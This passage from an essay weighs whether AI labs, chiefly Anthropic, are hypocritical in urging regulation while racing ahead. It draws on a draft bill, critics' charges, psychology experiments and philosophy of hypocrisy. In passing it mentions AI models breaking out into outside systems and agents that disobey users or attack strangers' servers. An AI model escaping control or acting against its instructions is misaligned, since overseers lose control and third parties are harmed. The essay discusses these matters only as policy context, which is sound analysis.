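However, Sacks was attacking a draft bill, which can differ from the framework behind it. A company spokesperson said the draft represents the framework's proposals. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the revenue and spending test as part of the framework, but its summary of the draft refers only to "covered developers". Sacks's start-up example is wrong if the draft keeps the test, but he has a strong point if it doesn't. Legislators can settle this by reading the draft's definition of "covered developers", without judging anyone's honesty.

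Even with the test, the choice of 10²⁵ matters to some companies. Consider a firm that earns $600 million a year from AI and trains its largest model with 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's rule would cover it, but a threshold of 10²⁷ would not. The firm is not a start-up, but it may be a rival that Anthropic would like to see burdened with compliance. Anthropic's threshold is also lower than the 10²⁶ in California's SB 53, a law on transparency about AI risks that Anthropic endorsed in 2025.

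According to the framework, dangerous models may need less computing power as methods improve, which is a respectable reason for a low threshold. Independent experts also support parts of Anthropic's design. LawAI, a legal research institute, calls computing thresholds an excellent first filter but recommends combining them with exemptions and capability tests. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published an argument for regulating companies according to features such as their annual spending on AI, instead of regulating particular models. Neither source proves that 10²⁵ is the right number, but they show that there can be reasons other than Anthropic's advantage for a rule that combines computing power with company size.

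Sacks wrote in October that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On this point, then, he and Anthropic disagree about where to draw the line. One way to test Anthropic's motives would be to offer it a higher computing threshold with the same company-size test and stronger duties for the firms still covered. This offer should appeal to a company that wanted above all to restrain the most dangerous developers, but not to one that wanted to burden its weaker rivals.

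### Self-interest without hypocrisy

Hypocrisy and self-interest can both make people distrust a lab, but in this dispute evidence of one is often evidence against the other. A lab that asks for a rule it already follows is not a hypocrite, but the rule adds nothing to its own burden and may add a lot to its rivals'. Analysts at Fudan University read Amodei's policy writing partly in this way. They argue that by stressing Anthropic's support for state AI laws, he presents its early compliance to investors as an advantage. If a lab doesn't yet follow the rule it asks for, it looks like a hypocrite, but it is also asking for something that would hurt it.

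Critics who look only for hypocrisy will therefore worry most about the speed limit on self-improvement, where Anthropic does much less than it recommends, even though that proposal is among the less suspicious on grounds of self-interest. The risk reports deserve closer scrutiny for self-interest, because Anthropic already writes them and would like everyone else's to resemble its own.

Self-interest can lead a company to support regulation and then shape the details. The draft bill is the clearest example from Anthropic's conduct in 2026. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* and Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) describe its main terms. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered the critics in a post quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not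 Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The computing threshold was not among the four main criticisms Cimino identified.

| Detail of the draft | How it could help Anthropic | A public reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| A court can halt a model only if there is an imminent danger of damage above $1 billion, or of death or serious injury to over 50 people | A forced halt becomes unlikely | The power is open to abuse, and the figures come from Californian law |
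| Only the Commerce Department can ask for a halt | Other agencies cannot stop its models | Officials could otherwise use the power against a company they disliked |
| Federal law overrides state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | It has one set of rules to follow, perhaps a weaker one | Some members of Congress will not pass a bill that leaves the states free |
| Labs may pay their evaluators, who need no government licence | It can choose a lenient evaluator | Evaluators must register, and their pay may not depend on the result |

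The pattern is better evidence of bias than any single clause, because each detail has a possible defence but it would be a coincidence if the public interest had favoured Anthropic every time. Other parts of the draft don't fit the pattern. They would let a court halt a lab's internal use of a model as well as its release, and require labs to report when a model breaks out and reaches outside systems. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who considers the draft "pretty reasonable". Bullock thinks it is better than a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, on what evaluators may see, but weaker on government rule-making and emergency shutdowns.

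Bullock suggests distrust of the executive branch as a motive between greed and public spirit. The Trump administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February and forced the suspension of its best models in June. A company with that experience has some reason to want a judge's approval required before the government can stop a model, even if it sincerely wants the government to have that power. The fear may be justified and still lead to a bad law, since a government that can't easily abuse the power may also be unable to use it in time.

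The clause on state law is the hardest to reconcile with what Anthropic had said in public. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that the company lobbied Congress that year against stopping the states from regulating AI. Because the lobbying hurt the company by angering White House officials, it is fairly good evidence of sincerity. The June framework said that Congress should not override state law without a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Critics say the October draft was weaker than the framework and overrode some state laws anyway. Six weeks later, Amodei wrote that federal law should be a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

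Asking for less in private than in public is stronger evidence of insincerity than racing is, because fear of rivals doesn't explain the discrepancy. Suppose the first senator thinks that a sincere lab would circulate such a draft with probability 0.3, perhaps as an opening bid, and an insincere one with probability 0.8. Her belief that the lab is sincere would fall from 0.47 to 0.25, a much bigger drop than the racing caused. Her belief in the danger after the warning would fall only from 0.41 to 0.35.

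There are two possible innocent explanations for the difference between the draft and the November essay. Cimino says that the draft was an early text for discussion, that it left out ideas too new to turn into legal language, and that the company will revise the part on state law. Amodei may also have changed his mind after the criticism. If either explanation is right, the next draft should resemble the essay. If the company's lobbyists keep circulating the old terms, legislators should conclude that the essay is a poor guide to what Anthropic wants from them.

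Legislators need to separate the case for regulation from the details of the proposed rules, as the threshold for halting a model shows. Amodei cites the Hugging Face incident as one of his main reasons for wanting regulation. Mowshowitz points out that the incident caused neither a billion dollars in damage nor 50 deaths, and argues that it would have fallen below the draft's threshold. A committee can accept everything Amodei says about the danger of such incidents and still write a lower threshold than the one his company proposed.

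## How audiences respond to advocates who do not follow their own advice

Most climate scientists have a larger carbon footprint than the public they advise, which sometimes leads listeners to question their sincerity. Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016) describes two large online surveys by Shahzeen Attari and two colleagues. Participants read one of 18 descriptions of a climate researcher who advises people to fly less, save energy at home and use public transport. They found the researcher much less credible, and were less willing to follow the advice, if the researcher had a large footprint. Attari concluded that advocates of saving energy must "be the change they wish to see".

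Those surveys were about private habits, whereas the racing labs want laws. Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019), in *Climate change communicators’ carbon footprints affect their audience’s policy support*, tested whether an advocate's conduct also affects support for public policy. They recruited 3,646 American adults through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant imagined attending a talk by a leading climate researcher who advises the audience to save energy and recommends one of six policies, such as taxing carbon emissions or regulating carbon dioxide as a pollutant. Someone then asks how much energy he uses at home. In one version, he has a modest house, efficient appliances and green electricity. In the other, he has a large house and a high energy bill, and hasn't yet switched to green electricity or bought better appliances. About 300 people read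 each combination of policy and house.

On a scale from −1 to +1, the researcher's average credibility was 0.51 with the modest house and 0.07 with the large one. (The 2016 figures were 0.55 and 0.00.) Support for the policies changed much less. Participants rated their policy on a five-point scale, and average support was about 0.2 points lower with the large house for five of the six policies. For the sixth, investment in renewable energy, the difference was only 0.07 points, which could easily be due to chance. Average support was neutral or better for every policy, even with the large house.

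The standard errors in the paper imply that 0.2 points is a little under a quarter of a standard deviation, which psychologists would usually call a small effect. The true difference for any one policy could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.34 points. The advocate's hypocrisy therefore reduced his credibility a lot but reduced support for his policies only a little.

Advocating a policy seems to do little harm to a scientist's credibility. Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* describes an experiment in which researchers posted invented statements on Facebook, attributed to a Dr David Wilson. His credibility hardly changed when he advocated policies, and fell slightly only when he called for more nuclear power plants. Attari and colleagues similarly found that recommending nuclear power lowered their researcher's credibility by about 0.07, while the large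 house lowered it by about 0.42.

### What the house experiment measured

The drop in credibility partly reflects how the team measured it. Participants rated six statements, one of which was that the researcher's behaviour matched his advice, and anyone who had read about the large house should have disagreed with that one. Moving from "agree" to "disagree" on that statement alone lowers the score by 0.17, more than a third of the difference between the two versions. But other statements concerned his sincerity and the quality of his advice. Answers to all six tended to correlate, so participants probably thought worse of him on those points too.

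Attari and colleagues think credibility is probably the main influence on support for a policy. Of the 34 participants who heard about the carbon tax and found the researcher least credible, 26 opposed the tax. Of the 81 who found him most credible, 69 supported it. But the study randomly assigned only the researcher's house, not how credible participants found him. Participants gave their opinion of the tax before they rated the researcher, so opponents of carbon taxes may have rated him less credible for proposing one. The results for nuclear power suggest that something like this happened. If credibility affected support as strongly as the correlation implies, the large house should have cut support for nuclear power by about 0.4 points, which is twice the actual difference.

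The design also limits what we can learn about the labs from the experiment. The researcher had asked his audience to save energy at home, so his large house contradicted his own advice. He would not have contradicted himself if he had recommended only the tax and said he would gladly pay it along with everybody else. The labs mostly argue in this second way, which the experiment did not test. The experiment also had no version in which nobody asked about his house, so it is unclear whether the large house reduced support or the modest one increased it.

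### Reform

In another experiment, with 1,772 participants, the same team tested whether an advocate could recover his credibility. In one version, the researcher still lived extravagantly. In a second, he had fitted efficient light bulbs and adjusted his thermostat, and in a third he had also moved to a smaller house and installed solar panels and better insulation. Three parallel versions were about flying. Participants found the unreformed researcher about as lacking in credibility as the high-footprint researcher in the 2016 study, and both reformed researchers about as credible as one with a low footprint. Participants' intentions to save energy also recovered when the researcher had reformed.

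This experiment included no questions about policies, so it does not show whether reform also restores support for a law. It compared its participants with those in the 2016 surveys, which is a weaker comparison than one between groups assigned at random in a single experiment.

Surprisingly, the researcher regained about as much of participants' trust by changing light bulbs and a thermostat as by moving house. A lab might likewise regain the public's trust with a gesture that hardly affects how fast it develops AI. But participants read in the story that the researcher had reformed and had no reason to doubt it, whereas the public has to decide whether to believe a lab that says it has delayed a training run.

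In Behavioral Scientist's *No One's Perfect*, the researchers say they were surprised that people reacted more strongly to energy use at home than to flying, although flying adds much more to a researcher's footprint. Perhaps people respond to signs of extravagance and pay little attention to the amount of harm. But Attari and colleagues mention a more flattering explanation, that many people think a researcher's job requires flying. If so, people make much the same allowance for circumstances that Aikin recommends. They might also accept the labs' excuse that rivals leave them no choice, if they believe it.

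### Accusations of greed, fraud and incompetence

Critics accuse the labs of self-interest as well as hypocrisy. *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) compared the effects of several accusations against scientists. Participants read invented or little-known scientific claims, such as a Dr Martinez's claim that a chemical in a foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. For half of the test claims, they also read a criticism, such as that Dr Martinez's study had no control group or that the powder's manufacturer had paid him as a consultant for over eight years. They then rated each claim on a six-point scale, with instructions to judge its truth and not the researcher.

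The table shows how far each criticism lowered the ratings, in standard deviations.

| Criticism | 439 students | 199 adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study was flawed | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| The scientist fabricated data for this study | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| The scientist fabricated data for an earlier study | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| The scientist had a conflict of interest | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| The scientist's university had very low standards | 0.05 | 0.06 |
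| The scientist's peers considered him or her sloppy | 0.11 | 0.08 |

The last two effects were not statistically significant, and the first four did not differ reliably from one another. The team had expected the flawed study to matter more than a conflict of interest.

It was reasonable for participants to trust a paid consultant less, because they never saw any data and had only the scientist's word. A conflict of interest is a weaker objection to the study itself, since it does not change the data, whereas a missing control group means that the study cannot support the claim. Participants' doubts also seem to have been proportionate. On a scale from 1 (strong support) to 6 (strong opposition), one claim had an average rating of 3.03 without any criticism. The four effective criticisms shifted ratings toward opposition by roughly 0.6 to 0.9 points on average, which would move that claim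 only a little past the middle of the scale. People mostly became unsure of the claims and did not conclude that the opposite was true.

It is more worrying that they ignored incompetence. If the public treats the labs the same way, it will pay more attention to Anthropic's share sale than to its models breaking into outside systems, even though the break-ins are better evidence of whether the company can control what it builds.

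Barnes and colleagues did not include an accusation of hypocrisy. In standard deviations, the conflict of interest had about twice the effect that the large house had on support for climate policies, but this comparison is very rough. People's existing opinions about carbon taxes are hard to shift, while hardly anyone has a prior opinion about foot powder and cancer. Dr Martinez's claim also suited the company that paid him, whereas a lab that calls its own product dangerous appears to be speaking against its interests, unless the audience suspects it wants rules that would hurt its rivals more.

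### How reasonable people find "you do it too"

An accusation can also be effective when people don't think it fair. In *The (Un)Reasonableness of Ad Hominem Fallacies*, Van Eemeren, Meuffels and Verburg (2000) asked Dutch pupils, most of them 17, to judge three kinds of personal attack. The pupils read 48 short dialogues and rated the second speaker's reply from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). Of the three kinds, they rated direct insults the least reasonable, followed by suspicions about the other person's motives. They rated tu quoque replies the most reasonable, as when one person criticises another's statistics and the other retorts that the critic's own are no better.

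*The Conventional Validity Of The Pragma-Dialectical Freedom Rule* (2002) compares this experiment with later ones and shows that ratings depend on the setting of the discussion. In one replication, 38 people who judged domestic and political discussions gave tu quoque replies an average of 4.85, slightly above the 4.73 they gave replies the researchers considered sound. In scientific discussions, the averages for tu quoque in six studies ranged from 3.22 to 3.78, below the middle of the scale. Participants in two Spanish replications rated the three attacks in the same order, but they were noticeably more tolerant of personal attacks in political discussions than in scientific or domestic ones.

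To check whether the pupils merely disliked rudeness, the team asked 24 people to explain some of their ratings in writing. Of the explanations the researchers could interpret, 86% were about the quality of the argument, for example that a remark was irrelevant, and 11% were about manners.

Ordinary people tend to reject tu quoque when the purpose of a discussion is to find out what is true, and to accept it when people are discussing how to behave towards one another, so they are not simply fooled by it. This fits Govier's suggestion that a tu quoque reply is usually a complaint about the speaker rather than an attempt to refute a principle. The AI dispute involves both kinds of discussion. Someone might think "but you are racing too" is a fair reply to Amodei in a political debate but a silly one in a seminar on whether AI agents can escape their controls. People who call the reply reasonable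 do not necessarily think that Amodei is wrong.

In *Seemingly unreasonable Ad hominem fallacies and legitimate personal attacks*, Garssen (2008) considers it fair to question speakers' expertise if they have relied on it, but a fallacy otherwise, because it is then an attempt to exclude them from the discussion.

Audiences find it hard to tell a fair challenge to a speaker's credibility from a fallacious attack on the speaker. *Toward an experimental account of argumentation* (Lillo-Unglaube, Canales-Johnson and colleagues, 2014) reviews an experiment that included a dialogue about a museum. The curator says that the renovated building is perfectly safe and can reopen. A journalist replies that he may know about art but doesn't know about the building's safety. The researchers classed this as a fallacy because the curator had not appealed to his expertise, but participants rated such replies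 as neither reasonable nor unreasonable. Their uncertainty is understandable, because the curator offered little besides his word. The same uncertainty could help a lab's critics if audiences accept a remark about the lab's conduct as a fair question about its credibility even when the lab has given reasons that anyone can check.

### Wrong, untrustworthy or not entitled to speak

In *On the Perception of Moral Standing to Blame*, Ghezae, Yang and Yu studied standing directly. In five studies with 1,316 Americans, they examined how appropriate and legitimate people think it is for a particular person to blame a wrongdoer. According to the *Supplementary Materials for On the perception of moral standing to blame*, the first study is about Ryan, a chef who ignores a customer's request for very little salt and tells someone about it the next day. In one version, the listener is also a chef and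 has a problematic past.

Ghezae and colleagues argue from their results that people judge a blamer's standing by how committed he seems to be to the moral rule, and that his past behaviour is one sign of this commitment. Their hypothesis closely resembles Todd's commitment account. If they are right, Todd has described how people think about standing, but people might still be mistaken about who has it. People can also dislike a hypocrite without rejecting what he says. *On the Perception of Moral Standing to Blame* gives the example of a patient, who need not dismiss a diagnosis just because he finds the doctor unlikeable.

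To separate the three conclusions people draw from hypocrisy, experimenters would have to ask the same participants whether a proposal is good, whether they believe the person making it, and whether that person is entitled to make it. Attari and colleagues asked about support for the policy and the researcher's credibility, but not about his right to recommend the policy. Their credibility score also combines the quality of his advice with his sincerity, although a person can give good advice insincerely.

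Even a clear effect on persuasion would not show whether the audience had reasoned well. Everyone who read about the carbon tax read the same case for it. Some participants may have thought that the researcher's large house made the tax a bad idea, which is a mistake. Others may have been relying on his expert opinion and decided to trust it less, which may be sensible. Either response could have produced the 0.2-point difference. A study could distinguish them by adding a second scientist who lived in a modest house and had independently reached the same view. Participants who had only lost faith in the first scientist should then support the tax about as much as if he had lived modestly too. Those who thought his house counted against the tax itself would have no reason to change their minds.

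### From a scientist's house to a company

None of these experiments was about an AI company, and there are reasons to expect people to react differently to one. A lab that slows down may lose its place to a rival, whereas a researcher who insulates his house doesn't lose his job to a colleague who hasn't. If audiences make allowances for circumstances, as they may have done for flying, they should judge a lab less harshly than the researcher with the large house. But they also have more reason to suspect a lab's motives, because the researcher had nothing obvious to gain from a carbon tax. Barnes and colleagues cite earlier research in which people in Britain and Australia put less faith in the findings of scientists employed or funded by private companies.

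An experiment about AI labs could show every participant the same proposal, such as a compulsory wait before a new model helps to build its successor, and vary whether it comes from a lab that already waits, a lab that doesn't, or a university institute. Hypocrisy alone would not explain a difference in how participants respond to the two labs, because the lab that already waits would also lose less from the rule, and some participants might distrust it for that reason. The experimenters would therefore have to tell participants how much each lab would lose, and vary that loss separately from the lab's conduct.

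The participants in the policy experiment were also unrepresentative. About 40% called themselves liberal or extremely liberal, and only about 14% conservative or extremely conservative. They answered immediately after reading a short story, and Attari and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how long the effects last or whether support in a survey leads to political action. They cite research by Levine and Kline, which found that legislators respond far more to organised activists than to public opinion. A lab's hypocrisy might therefore do more damage by giving its organised opponents something to campaign on than by reducing public support for its proposals.

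## How the charge of hypocrisy is used in the politics of AI regulation

People who campaign for or against AI laws usually accuse a lab of hypocrisy to achieve something beyond recording a moral fault. In *Hypocrisy in Politics*, O'Brien and Whelan (2022) examine how the accusation affects debate. They doubt that hypocrisy in politics is bad, and argue that even if it is, calling it out is worse.

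They count any mismatch between what people tell others to do and what they do themselves as hypocrisy. On their view, the accusation attacks the speaker's character or, more often in politics, his standing, but neither attack bears on whether his claim is true. The accusation is appealing because finding an embarrassing fact about an opponent takes less work than refuting him, and people then treat that fact as a refutation. When students at Oxford campaigned for the removal of a statue of the imperialist Cecil Rhodes, opponents pointed out that one campaigner held a Rhodes scholarship, and some spoke as if that settled whether the statue should stay.

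The word "hypocrisy" also covers too many different faults. A politician who backs tough drug laws and has taken cocaine may be a liar or merely weak-willed, and lying is usually much worse. O'Brien and Whelan would like critics to identify the underlying fault and name it. In Anthropic's case, "you withdrew your promise to pause" is more informative to a senator than "you are hypocrites", and the company can't answer it by arguing about the definition of hypocrisy.

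O'Brien and Whelan doubt that people who will never agree about an issue like abortion could even agree that hypocrites should not lecture them about it. Their reason is that people find hypocrisy much more readily in their enemies than in their friends. Larry Craig, a senator from Idaho, had supported measures against homosexuality and then solicited sex in a men's bathroom. His supporters could see a man who failed to live up to a good principle, while his critics saw a fraud.

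Probably the best objection to O'Brien and Whelan is that voters need to know whom they can rely on. Someone who votes for a candidate because of her green policies can't watch what she does in office every day, so any sign that she won't carry them out is useful. O'Brien and Whelan reply that inconsistency is a poor guide to what a politician will do in office, since Craig's conduct does not seem to have made people doubt that he would keep opposing gay rights. But they concede that inconsistency can be a reason to investigate.

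That concession matters more for companies than for politicians. Many of O'Brien and Whelan's examples concern private life, such as an affair or a child's school, and they worry that people, especially women, will have to give up their privacy to be heard. The proposed laws would regulate a lab's release schedule, which is not private in that sense. Critics can therefore press a lab to explain itself without causing the loss of privacy that O'Brien and Whelan fear.

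### Two ways to stop being a hypocrite

A racing lab can remove the mismatch between its words and its conduct by slowing down, or it can stop asking for rules. Brunero, in *Hypocrisy and Conditional Requirements*, shows why this matters for what the norm against hypocrisy actually says. Let *p* be "the lab demands that developers slow down", *q* be "the lab slows down", and R mean "morality requires that". The norm could then take three forms:

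- *p* → R*q*: if the lab demands a slowdown, morality requires it to slow down.
- not-*q* → R(not-*p*): if the lab doesn't slow down, morality requires it to stop demanding a slowdown.
- R(*p* → *q*): morality requires the lab not to combine the demand with racing.

Brunero defends the third. Against the first, he imagines criticising a friend, out of grumpiness, for taking a break from writing a paper. Breaks are harmless, and his bad temper can't make it wrong for him to take one himself. Against the second, he considers a member of a fascist party who doesn't intend to leave. It would be odd if the member's failure to leave gave him a serious moral reason not to criticise the other members.

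A lab violates the norm against hypocrisy only if it demands a slowdown while racing. It can comply by demanding a slowdown and slowing down, by slowing down silently, or by racing silently. The norm doesn't rank these options, although silent racing is clearly the worst if the danger is real. Brunero accepts that someone can stop being a hypocrite by changing the wrong thing and end up morally worse.

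In *The Walk and the Talk* (2019), Daniela Dover denies that it is wrong in itself to criticise others for something one does too. One of her examples is Harold, a governor who cracks down on men who hire prostitutes while hiring them himself. If hiring prostitutes is wrong, his criticism was correct and he should stop hiring them; if it isn't, he should drop the criticism. What he should do depends on whether the practice is wrong, and merely making his words match his conduct achieves nothing. In a passage Brunero quotes, Dover writes that "it is better to be half right than all wrong".

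Brunero answers that his version of the norm never requires Harold to drop a correct criticism. It also explains why Harold seems to have a problem that fellow clients who keep quiet don't have. Dover would say this further problem is Harold's insincerity. The dispute makes little difference to a racing lab, because neither philosopher thinks racing obliges it to be silent.

Dover also gives a reason to keep listening to hypocrites. Criticism can start an exchange in which both sides learn how they look to each other, though people tend to think of it as a punishment or a lesson. In one example, Harriet complains that Dave made no time for her when she was depressed, although she had recently neglected him in the same way. Dover thinks Harriet ought to make amends to Dave and tell him what he did, and that she still ought to tell him even if she fails to make amends. Similarly, a lab that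 has not fully accounted for its own models' break-ins should still speak up about a rival's, and Congress should listen.

### The same racing, opposite laws

David Sacks made the best known general accusation against Anthropic in October 2025, when he wrote that it was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt start-ups. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder, which links the attack to Anthropic's support for California's transparency law.

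By August 2026 Sacks was arguing against any regulatory agency for AI. He called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers, and predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval and that China would gain an advantage. These objections deserve an answer, but their strength doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives. A self-interested motive also doesn't show that a rule is bad. In *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, Kahn (2026) grants that big restaurant chains find it easier than small ones to comply with food safety rules. He still thinks the public is better off with the rules, and even with them San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants. Amodei replied to Sacks and others that Anthropic tries hard to write proposals that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones, a claim that the dispute over the computing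 threshold tests.

Other critics of the same conduct want more restraint. Common Dreams reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that they were "gambling with our lives". On 12 September Representative Ro Khanna said that Amodei's first essay "doesn't go nearly far enough". According to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026), he called for a ban on self-improving AI, and for civil liability and criminal penalties when companies create AI that breaks the law. He also asked Amodei to publish his own estimate of the probability of doom.

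Sacks and Khanna agree that the labs warn of disaster while continuing to build. Sacks concludes that the warnings are a pretext, because the labs could stop if they meant them. Khanna says the danger is real, so the law must force companies to do what they will not do voluntarily. Their different assumptions lead to different conclusions, so a legislator cannot decide how to vote just by knowing that the labs are hypocrites. She also needs evidence about how dangerous the models are and what the rules would cost.

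Supporters and opponents of AI regulation could make some of the same accusations against the labs. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, said the labs' talk of a slowdown sounded like "pre-IPO marketing", according to Daily Sabah. On the eve of Anthropic's stock market debut, a coalition that included AI safety advocates accused the company of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation", an accusation Sacks could also have made.

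The accusers have interests too. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected more than 10,000 posts from the weeks around Coxon's resignation and sorted those from several dozen accounts into nine lines of attack on people who warn about AI. Many of the accounts had links to the AI industry, its political groups or the White House, and each line of attack became much more common straight after Coxon resigned. Johnston concludes that the accusation of running a paid influence campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". But he chose accounts that were already promoting the attacks, and some had no known ties to the industry, so his figures don't measure how much of the backlash the industry produced. Even if the industry had produced all of it, Sacks might still be right about the queues.

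### A company that asks for nothing

A company that races to develop AI without asking for regulation can avoid the charge of hypocrisy because it has made no demand that its conduct could contradict. O'Brien and Whelan note that a person with no principles cannot be a hypocrite, but that is not a reason to admire him. Mark Zuckerberg has principles, but his position in September shows how a company can avoid the charge.

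Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown three days after Amodei's essay. He argued that each lab has a duty and a motive to train its models only as fast as it safely can, and needs no agreement with the others to do so. His reasons were that people won't use agents that act against their instructions and that companies are liable for the harm their systems cause (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). He supported independent evaluators and said that Meta had committed most of its computing power to serving people instead of "racing towards recursive self-improvement". According to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), Meta had also delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safer, and he pointed out that it had not first asked its rivals to do the same.

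Zuckerberg also has a positive reason to oppose a slowdown run by a few leading companies. His August essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, argues for distributing superintelligence widely instead of centralising it. In a later interview, reported in The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is 'quite dangerous'*, he said he worried much more about a small number of labs controlling such a capable technology, and called it "quite dangerous" that some labs train more advanced models without releasing them. In his view, withholding a model for safety reasons can itself increase the danger.

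Zuckerberg doesn't ask for a law that would make everyone slow down, so he can't be a hypocrite for failing to slow down himself. Meta is about to release a larger model, code-named Watermelon, but doing so contradicts nothing he has said. Meta may be racing less than Anthropic if its commitment on computing power is genuine, but this charge of hypocrisy wouldn't apply even if it were racing harder.

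Meta still faces some charges of hypocrisy. Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* asks how Zuckerberg's talk of a "balance of power" fits with the tens of millions of dollars Meta is spending against candidates who favour regulating AI. Zuckerberg also sounds rather like Amodei when he discusses teenagers. In the same interview, he said that Meta was limiting how much teenagers use its apps and that he wanted YouTube and TikTok to accept the same terms, because otherwise restricting Instagram would send teenagers to its rivals.

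These views are consistent if the market rewards safe AI but punishes limits on teenagers. The real disagreement between Zuckerberg and Amodei is over whether it does. Customers have an obvious reason to reject an agent that disobeys them, but much less reason to reject one that does what they asked and attacks a stranger's servers along the way. Liability may supply the missing incentive if the victim can trace the attack and the company can pay for the damage. If Zuckerberg is wrong about these incentives, his policy is dangerous even if Meta follows it faithfully.

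### Whether the charge silences companies or reforms them

Isserow and Klein hope that fear of being called hypocrites will make people condemn one another less harshly, but O'Brien and Whelan worry that it will make them "abandon even lip service to the right views". Many democracies preach human rights while violating them, and the world would be worse if they stopped preaching in order to be consistent. The labs are in the situation described in a forum post, *Hufflepuff Cynicism on Hypocrisy*, which argues that people need to be able to discuss better ways of doing things before they have adopted them, especially when a group is trying to coordinate.

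An example with invented numbers shows when a company would choose silence. Suppose a company gains 2 by asking for rules, perhaps because its staff approve, loses 5 by slowing down, and loses 6 if it gets a reputation for hypocrisy. The middle column gives the payoffs for a company that has never asked for rules. A company that has already asked for them would also lose 4 by going back on its word.

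| What the company does | If it has never asked for rules | If it has already asked for them |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for rules and races | 2 − 6 = −4 | −4 |
| Asks for rules and slows down | 2 − 5 = −3 | −3 |
| Asks for nothing and races | 0 | −4 |

The company that has never called for regulation does best to stay silent, and a more painful accusation of hypocrisy gives it more reason to do so. The company that has already called for regulation does best to slow down. The charge may therefore discourage new supporters of regulation while putting useful pressure on existing ones. If the loss from slowing down were 50 instead of 5, however, an equally painful accusation would not make either company slow down. Public pressure is more likely to produce risk reports, which require little sacrifice, than a shared limit on how fast companies develop AI.

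Events in 2026 offer some support for the more hopeful view. Critics had been questioning Amodei's motives for months, and in November he asked for more regulation than he had in September, though nobody can count the companies that decided to say nothing. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators four days after Coxon's resignation, but Coxon may have had little to do with it. The Hugging Face incident had already happened, and by Johnston's account more than 1,000 lab employees had endorsed pacing in July. Amodei's change of position on state laws after critics attacked Anthropic's draft bill is better evidence of pressure.

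Those critics had identified a particular clause, much as O'Brien and Whelan recommend. Exposing an inconsistency can also help the public understand the rule itself. Brian Carey argues in *Hypocrisy and Epistemic Injustice* (2024) that hypocrites can mislead people about how demanding an obligation is. If a lab recommends full access for evaluators but quietly gives them less, legislators may underestimate how burdensome full access would be.

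Critics can also influence companies that haven't called for regulation if they object to the racing itself. In the example, a penalty of 4 for any company that races, whatever it says, would make slowing down the best choice even for the company that had never asked for rules. Zuckerberg has also given critics something specific to check. They can ask Meta to let an outsider measure how much of its computing power goes to serving people and how much to building the next model.
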